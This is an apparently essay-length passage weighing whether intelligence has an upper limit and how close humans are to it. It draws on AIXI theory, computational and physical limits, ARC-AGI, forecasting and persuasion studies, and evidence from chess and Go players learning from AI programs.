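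Suppose there are only two environments. In each, the agent presses a left or right button once. In Leftland, pressing left earns a reward of 1 and pressing right earns nothing. In Rightland, the rewards are the other way round. Agent L always presses left, and agent R always presses right. On reference machine M, the shortest description of Leftland takes 2 bits and the shortest description of Rightland takes 5. On machine N, these lengths are reversed.

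| Reference machine | Weight of Leftland | Weight of Rightland | Score of L | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.25 | About 0.03 |
| N | 1/32 | 1/4 | About 0.03 | 0.25 |

L is eight times as intelligent as R according to M, and the ratio is reversed according to N. The agents are the same in both cases, and neither has made a mistake, since neither can tell which environment it is in. An AIXI using M's weights would press left, so it would be perfect by M's standard and come last by N's. If the two environments had equal weight, L and R would tie.

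Leike and Hutter proved that the same thing happens with the full list of computable environments. For any AIXI, there are weights under which it scores as close to 0 as you like while some other agent scores as close to 1 as you like. There are also weights that make any given computable agent, including one that does nothing, almost the most intelligent agent possible.

The wrong weights can also stop AIXI from learning. Suppose it starts out nearly certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some fixed routine. While it follows the routine, it sees what it would see if this belief were false, so the belief never weakens. It will leave the routine only if it expects almost no reward from staying. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, AIXI could forever follow a routine that gets one digit in three right, although random guessing would get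 half of them right.

A machine with such weights may seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine to use instead. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by looking at how easily universal machines can imitate each other, and proved that his method gives no answer. We could insist on machines that need only a short translator to imitate some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

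Another suggestion is to do without weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. L and R are both Pareto optimal, because each wins in some environment. But Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are included. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else, so no other agent can match it everywhere. Pareto optimality is therefore no use as a standard of perfection.

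A third idea is to require only that an agent eventually does well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help with AIXI's failure to learn, and some agents that explore more approach the best possible results on average, whatever the reference machine. But an agent that tries everything will sometimes try something disastrous. If it falls into a trap it can't escape, it can still meet the standard by doing as well as possible inside the trap. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that this is a good definition either.

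### Limits on every machine

Some limits apply to every machine, whichever tasks we choose. For example, no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. D runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

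Gödel's result about unprovable truths follows from this, at least for systems that prove only true statements. Suppose such a system could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then list the system's proofs until it reached the one about a given program. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

These results show that no machine can answer every question of certain kinds, but they don't show that any particular question is unanswerable. For example, we know that the program "print 1 and stop" will stop and that "print 1 for ever" won't. If a machine gives only correct answers but sometimes gives none, someone could always make a better one by adding a correct answer that it lacks, so there is no best possible machine for this task.

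Müller denies that undecidable questions limit our knowledge, because he thinks they often have no answer. His example is geometry. Without Euclid's rule about parallel lines, his other rules don't settle whether the angles of a triangle always add up to 180°. The angles do in ordinary geometry but not in some others, and Müller says the question has no answer for what these geometries have in common.

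That is convincing for triangles, but it doesn't work for every undecidable statement. Suppose that a consistent system of arithmetic can't settle whether a certain program stops. If the program stopped after any finite number of steps, the system could prove that by going through them. The program must therefore run forever, so the question has an answer even though the system can't prove it.

Fox thinks these limits apply to every physical machine because, as far as physicists know, everything obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Even a machine that threw particles into a black hole and decoded the radiation that came out would compute nothing a Turing machine couldn't.

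Physics also limits how much a machine can compute. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine running on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In principle, a machine could release less heat by computing without erasing information, but it would still have to erase some to correct errors.

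In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum possible speed of a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given amount of energy can perform operations. If all the computer's mass were available as energy, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and it would be far hotter than the centre of the Sun.

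Brains are far below both limits. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses passed on ten signals a second, the brain would handle 10¹⁵ signals a second. Landauer's limit allows about seven million times as many bit erasures for the same power, and Lloyd's computer would perform more than 10³⁵ times as many operations. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many simple operations one signal is worth. But even if it is off by a factor of a million, Lloyd's limit is still far above the brain.

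The physical limits rule out a mind with unlimited speed or memory, and one that solves every problem by trying all the possibilities. If Lloyd's computer had been running since the Big Bang, it still couldn't have tried every string of 230 binary digits, even at one operation per string. It also couldn't store a complete table of chess, which has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions according to Schaeffer and colleagues. But physics doesn't prevent a machine from finding a better method than trying every possibility, and perfect play at chess might not need a complete table, just as perfect play at checkers didn't.

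### Could AI reach the ceiling of possible perfection?

The best possible performance on a single task is sometimes known. In checkers, a program reached it in 2007, if the task is never to lose from the normal starting position. Anyone can reach it in forecasting the coin by always answering 0.7. For many other tasks, a best possible performance exists but nobody knows what it is. A chess program that beats every human and every other program might still lose to perfect play.

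The question also has a definite meaning for a group of tasks if we list them and decide how much each counts. Suppose the tasks are checkers and forecasting, each worth half the marks. A machine that is perfect at both is perfect on the whole list. Someone who cares more about forecasting can give it more marks, which may reverse the ranking of two imperfect machines, but a machine that is perfect at both will still rank first.

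No agent can be perfect at everything, because success in some environments rules out success in others. An agent can't press left and right at the same time, so if it has to choose without knowing whether it is in Leftland or Rightland, it can't be sure of the full reward in both. Which choice is better depends on how much weight each environment gets, and the idea of intelligence doesn't determine those weights. If we choose them ourselves, AIXI defines perfect performance, but no computer could achieve it.

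So "AI reaches the ceiling of possible perfection" has no definite meaning for intelligence in general. Someone who thinks, as Chollet does, that humans are already close to the best possible intelligence also has to say which tasks they mean and what information and resources people may use.

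## How far humans stand from the best possible

For Chollet, the task that matters is learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he looked for a definition of intelligence that would let researchers compare machines with each other and with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* summarizes the definition as efficiency at acquiring skill in unknown tasks.

Suppose two students reach the same level in French, one after 300 hours and the other after 600. The faster one looks more intelligent, unless she grew up speaking Italian. *Chollet general intelligence test*, a guide to the mathematics, describes a ratio that accounts for such head starts. The numerator measures how much the new situations differ from what the learner has met before, and the denominator measures the learner's built-in assumptions and experience. A program that has studied a million chess games therefore scores lower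 than a beginner who plays equally well after fifty.

Chollet uses this idea to argue that people have little headroom, which is the distance between human performance and the best possible performance. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet objects to talk of an AI with an IQ of 10,000. He calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper limit, so raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than "making the tower taller". Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it. He grants that machines will have more speed and memory, but he counts these separately from intelligence and thinks people can get most of the benefit from external tools.

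Some tasks have a provable best possible performance, so we can measure how close a person comes to it. Suppose a friend picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and you must find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Nine answers can distinguish at most 2⁹, or 512, numbers, so no strategy can guarantee success in nine questions. Halving the range each time guarantees success in ten. A superintelligence could ask its questions faster, but it would still need ten to be certain of success. Someone whose strategy needs twelve is at 10/12, or about 83%, of the best possible efficiency.

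The limit changes if you know more. If you know your friend picks 7 half the time, you should ask about 7 first. Learning in general has the same difficulty. Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, but what counts as optimal under it depends on which reference machine you choose.

A ratio can also have a maximum and be far below it. No plant can store more than 100% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches it, but most crops store only 1 or 2%, even though photosynthesis has been evolving for more than two billion years. Ordinary solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. So Chollet needs evidence of how close people are to the maximum, as well as an argument that there is one.

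### Chollet's tests

Towell's evidence for Chollet's view is that people did much better than machines on ARC-AGI, the test Chollet designed to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Towell puts the human score at about 85%.

Machines have since caught up. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model of that name scored 97.5% on the original puzzles. Chollet had made them easy on purpose. In remarks collected on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he calls them the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible.

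Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires the solver to combine several ideas. The ARC Prize organisers checked that at least two people could solve each puzzle within two attempts. In 2025, The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* reported scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and 1–2% for OpenAI's o3. By February 2026, Google was reporting 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test set in small interactive worlds where the player has to work out the goal. People can complete all of them. The best machine score was 0.5% soon after the test's release in March 2026 and 30.2% in July. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

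Humans' lead over machines was never good evidence that people are near the limit of intelligence, just as the fastest runner in a village isn't necessarily near the limit for running. Most of that lead has now gone, so it no longer supports the claim at all. The new scores don't show that machines learn more efficiently than people, however. A twenty-year-old may have heard and read a few hundred million words, while developers train large models on trillions. A model that needs so much more experience to reach the same score is less intelligent by Chollet's definition, though that definition also accounts for what people inherit from evolution.

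These puzzles also can't measure how far a learner could surpass people, because the designers chose puzzles that people can solve.

### When a small gap matters

Even if people are close to the optimum, the remaining gap could be important. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it about 90% of the time.

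| Reliability at each step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Over ten steps, the first two workers' success rates differ by nine percentage points. Over a thousand steps, one almost never succeeds, while the other succeeds more than a third of the time. So an improvement that looks small on a short test can determine who can complete a long task.

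Chollet could reply that people check their work. If someone with 99% reliability catches nine out of ten mistakes before going on, their reliability rises to 99.9%. That is how people write long proofs and build aeroplanes. But checking takes time, so people close part of the gap in reliability by working more slowly.

The gains also run out eventually, as Chollet says they must. Over 100 steps, raising reliability from 99.99% to 100% per step adds only about one percentage point to the chance of getting every step right. Reliability also isn't the same as efficiency at learning, since a careless person may learn quickly. The arithmetic shows that a little room for improvement can be worth having, but it doesn't measure how much room people have.

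### Did evolution stop near the top?

Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that people are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that we started one only because we got there first. Human brains have changed little in the last 20,000 years, while people have gone from hunting mammoths to landing on the Moon. If our ancestors began building civilisations almost as soon as they were able to, they had no time to evolve much more intelligence than the task required. Greater intelligence may therefore be possible, just as later animals could walk better than the first ones to crawl onto land, which were presumably clumsy.

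Pinker used evolution to argue that some things may be beyond us, whereas Bostrom uses it to argue that other minds could do better and that we are near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation. But that range may be narrow. If only a universal explainer can build a civilisation, as Deutsch believes, then the first species able to build one already had everything that matters except speed and memory.

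The timing is also open to question. Our species is perhaps 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If Deutsch is right that people had good enough brains all along and their cultures held them back, then civilisation didn't begin as soon as brains were capable of it. Still, 300,000 years is short by evolutionary standards, so this weakens Bostrom's argument but doesn't refute it.

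In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepted that physics and the principles of computation may put an upper limit on intelligence, but he saw little reason to think human minds are close to it. He argued that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit only recently.

How surprising it would be to find humans near the limit depends on how progress slows down. If each improvement is smaller than the last, a species could spend most of its history close to the limit. For example, a level of 1 − 1/t, with t in years, reaches 0.99 in year 100 and stays above it from then on, so an observer at a random time would probably find the species near the top. Human evolution doesn't look much like that, because our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last three million years. But brain size doesn't measure Chollet's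 ratio, and nobody knows how that ratio changed.

A stronger reason to expect room for improvement is that brains must also meet demands unrelated to thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain has to run on about 20 watts. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer's wires can travel more than a million times faster. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this general point in "Is 'intelligence' a simple scalar quantity?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that AI will have its own limits, but see no reason why these should be close to the human level. However, these examples mostly concern speed and size, which Chollet already concedes.

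In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, Hutter asked what it would mean for intelligence to grow without limit, and distinguished thinking faster from becoming more intelligent. The intelligence score he had devised with Legg has a maximum, which AIXI achieves. This gives Chollet the upper limit he needs, but no one can calculate it, so no one can work out what fraction of it people achieve.

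### Closer to the optimum than to a honeybee?

Some people on the forum LessWrong have argued that humans are closer to an optimal mind than to a honeybee. A bee can learn which flowers have nectar, but it will never learn algebra, no matter how much time it has. If people can eventually learn anything, an optimal mind would only learn it sooner.

How far people are from the best possible mind depends on how we measure the distance. If we count the subjects a mind could ever learn, and people can learn all of them, people are already at the optimum. If we instead compare processing power in powers of ten, a person, with about 86 billion neurons, is nearly five powers of ten above a bee, which has about a million. Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is more than 35 powers of ten above the human brain, so on this scale people are much closer to the bee.

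Another reply is that an AI could be expert in many subjects at once, and could notice connections between them that no specialist would see. A good software engineer may know almost nothing about chemistry, law or geology, and can work on only one thing at a time. Humanity as a whole knows all of these subjects, but no one person does.

Intelligence may not have a single scale. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* argues this using the example of a language model that could write fluently but mixed up its characters' names after ten pages, a combination the post considers impossible in a human. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't one quantity, but reply that animal intelligence isn't either, and there is still an obvious gap between people and chimpanzees. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* compares the objection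 to dismissing machines larger than people because "largeness" is ill-defined.

That reply works if the machine is better than humans at every task we care about. If it is better at some and worse at others, we have to decide how much each task counts, though we can still measure how much room humans have to improve at each one.

Towell thinks Chollet's ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of learning is best for every possible problem. Suppose you have to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and every string is equally likely. For each string in which your guess is right, another has the same digits so far but the opposite digit next. Every method is therefore right half the time on average.

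But most of those strings have no pattern, and the world does, so the theorem doesn't show that people do badly at any problem they will actually meet. Towell's example of protein folding is more useful. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, whose interactions determine its shape. Researchers tried for decades to predict these shapes before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded. Towell thinks people struggled because they can consider only about seven things at once, and a notebook doesn't help them see a pattern that involves hundreds.

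AlphaFold shows that people had a lot of room to improve at predicting protein shapes. It doesn't show that they had much room to improve at intelligence in Chollet's sense, which is how efficiently they turn experience into skill, because AlphaFold's developers trained it on more than 100,000 known structures. A person who could study that many might also improve. But no one could do so in a lifetime and remember all the details, so learning efficiently isn't enough to make people good at the task.

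### A prediction about forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like chess. In many other areas, they say, there is a limit to how far error can be reduced, and human performance "is essentially near that limit".

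"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", especially when those humans work in teams with "simple automated tools". It made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". It also admitted that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or probability estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

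AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37th place out of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the forecasting cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things like the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

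This matches the prediction only in part. Only some of the questions were political, and they covered only about four months. The people who entered were not necessarily the best in the world, and first place doesn't show how far ahead the winner was. Good Judgment is the company behind the Superforecasters, a group of people with exceptional forecasting records. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that their method relies on teams. It also says the company has invited the leading AI companies to a direct contest, and none has accepted.

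ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that they were still ahead of AI in March 2026. In July, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means being statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters.

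Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*. On some questions, the institute shows AI systems the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. If a bet that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance that the event will happen. A system can match the market's accuracy by copying that number, without knowing anything about the subject. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

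*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with those market prices. Of the 527 tested by 11 August, none had clearly beaten the market after a correction for the number of comparisons. An AI system and the median superforecaster came closest. The evidence that people can beat the market is therefore no better than the evidence that machines can. Market prices may already be close to the best possible forecast, or there may not yet be enough questions to detect a better one.

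Parity is consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but it would also occur on the way to a large AI lead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI will level off at or just above the human level if people are near a limit, and otherwise it will keep improving. Suppose the best people and machines both have an average squared error of 0.08. Their equal scores don't show how much of that error is irreducible. If 0.075 is, a perfect forecaster could reduce the error by only about 6%, but if 0.04 is, by half.

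There is some reason to expect further improvement. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Ordinary forecasters were therefore not near the limit. AI can also find information that people would miss or lack time to look for. For one recent question, a bot read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

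If AI levels off at forecasting, that won't show that people are near the limit at other things. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. No machine will ever be much better than a child at Candy Land, but we can't infer anything from this about mathematics or engineering.

### The evidence on persuasion

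AI's lead is clearer in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group talked about something non-political.

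| Human persuaders | Points by which they changed opinions | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they changed opinions by 9.7 points, but the AI in the same experiment still beat them by 4.1 points.

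The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed opinions more.

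So the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed, as the hardware speed analogy would suggest. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, since slowness made the difference between losing and drawing in a 15-minute conversation. It is less of a problem for Chollet, who doesn't count speed as intelligence.

These three experiments don't test the prediction, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The fourth came a little closer to testing it by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

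Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a test of this kind, in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate willingly, so a donation needn't go against their interests. By that standard, nobody in these experiments acted against their self-interest, and the exact prediction has not been disproved. But the reason behind it, that human persuaders are already close to the limit, looks wrong for text conversations with strangers.

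The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. Persuasion by friends or face to face might give different results.

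In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions especially useful, because people who disagree about almost everything else can still check them.

### Doing better without understanding more

A machine can far outperform people at a task without understanding the subject any better than they do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI that makes far more claims than a human debater may therefore win an argument about a policy while understanding the policy less well.

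People can also understand a subject well and still have little room to improve at predicting it. Weather forecasts become useless about 15 days ahead because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones. Meteorologists understand this process and can explain why a better forecaster couldn't predict much further ahead.

Some forecasting questions depend more on understanding than others. Someone can predict an election accurately from polls without knowing why people vote as they do. Estimating how the result would affect the chance of a stock market crash is harder, because it requires some idea of what causes crashes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that AI had improved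 since then but was still behind the best superforecasters. They are now preparing a better test.

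## What people can learn from machines that have surpassed them

When a machine does better than people because it has found something they don't know, researchers can try to teach them what it found. Some results would tell us more about human limits than others:

| What people can do after the lessons | What this would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Solve new cases and explain the answers | They understand this idea | Whether they could understand every other idea |
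| Solve new cases without being able to explain the answers | They have picked up a skill | Whether they understand the idea behind it |
| Solve only the cases they studied | They have memorised the answers | Whether more study would help |
| Solve no more than before | These lessons failed | Whether better lessons would work |

One success would fit both Deutsch's view and Rees's. A long run of successes would favour Deutsch, unless researchers had chosen ideas that were easy to teach. Suppose one in ten of a machine's ideas were beyond human understanding. If researchers picked 13 at random, there would be a 25% chance that people could learn them all (0.9¹³). With 50 ideas, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

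### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure explores the moves that could follow. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network still contains many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that human players lack.

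The network turns each position into lists of up to 16,384 numbers, and Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to some weighted combination of them. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Suppose a list had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 after the chosen move but 4, 3 and 1 after a rejected one. The second number is higher after the chosen move, so it may represent something the program selects for. The researchers looked for a combination that scored at least as high at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected ones and used as few numbers as possible.

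This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and some that applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than one in five of a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. The earlier version learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

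The researchers then took 17,184 positions from human games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's games, and compared the numbers the network produced for each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero set than from the human set, which removed another 27.1%. Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages. A concept that passes the second stage fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a person may still have thought of it before.

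Four grandmasters took part in the experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

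| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the results by concept. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

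In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which tempted Black to push a pawn, and only then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players normally avoid this trade because the queen is worth more than the other two pieces together. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained what was wrong with Black's pawn move. The same player then found AlphaZero's move in two of four new puzzles for this concept, having found none before.

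That suggests the players understood at least some of AlphaZero's plans, though it is less clear that they understood the concept connecting the puzzles. Schut and colleagues concede that what the examples have in common may not be obvious, and warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture it. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise a kind of position without being able to describe it.

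The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. The researchers accept this possibility but think players this strong already look for such moves. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the earlier version of the program. They call the study a proof of concept because it had only four players and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones.

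The failures are just as hard to interpret. One concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards. Four examples may not have been enough to teach the concept, and the players couldn't see how AlphaZero would respond to the moves they preferred. In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

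For the dispute about human understanding, the study's biggest limitation is that the researchers set out to find teachable concepts. If AlphaZero has ideas that no set of examples can convey, the first stage would have removed them. The method also misses any concept that the network doesn't represent as a simple weighted combination. The study therefore shows that people can probably learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but not how much of it.

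### How Go players improved

Go provides much more data, because professional players have been learning from superhuman programs for years. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. After losing to a later version in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, that version then lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, so it was also well short of perfect play.

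In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the best move found by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's move gives a 60% chance and the human's gives 55%, the human's move scores 100 − (60 − 55), or 95.

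The scores changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues looked separately at the move in each game that first produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. These novel moves improved by about 1.1 points, and all other moves by about 0.6. Novel moves used to score about 0.6 points lower than the others, but that gap almost disappeared. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so an improvement of 0.6 points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

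*Computers and chess masters* describes a study that gives stronger evidence than the timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, whereas players with access did. In another study it describes, the quality of play stayed roughly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. So players may have needed a program to experiment with, not just AlphaGo's games to look at.

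They could have improved by copying. Human players have chosen the same moves as AI much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that they may be copying its solutions. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorised moves could explain the whole improvement:

- They left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
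- They looked at later parts of the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, which would take the game out of any memorised sequence. These replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the records, dated just before the programs appeared. If people had only been copying the programs' new ideas, their moves should no longer have looked so novel. The increase in novelty hardly changed.

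These tests are strong evidence that the players did more than memorise sequences. But they could have learned rules of thumb, such as when to play in a corner, and applied them to new positions without knowing why the rules work. Dealing with new cases is part of understanding, but the players weren't asked to explain their moves, so the study can't show how much of their improvement came from understanding.

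People are also still far behind machines at Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares players using Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. No human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A person rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Much of the gap may come from the program's ability to calculate more variations, which can't be taught to an unaided player, so we can't assume the whole gap consists of ideas that people have failed to learn.

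### Computer proofs before 2026

In mathematics, a machine can produce a result that experts accept but can't explain, and this happened long before recent AI systems. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by showing that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, their computer showed that any map that contained it and needed five colours could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five. If any map needed five colours, there would have to be a smallest one, and the reduction rules that out.

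People can understand that strategy completely, but they can't hold all the cases in mind. Other mathematicians later reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof in which a computer checked every logical step. That removed almost all doubt about the theorem, but the proof still depends on hundreds of cases.

Ruelle reports the mathematician Pierre Deligne's view that a proof serves both to make sure a statement is true and to help people understand it, particularly by relating it to other statements. Gonthier's work made the theorem more certain but did little to help people understand it. Ruelle also points out that people write long proofs without computers. A 255-page proof about the structure of finite groups seemed very long in 1963, but proofs of several hundred pages are no longer unusual.

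### The mathematics of 2026

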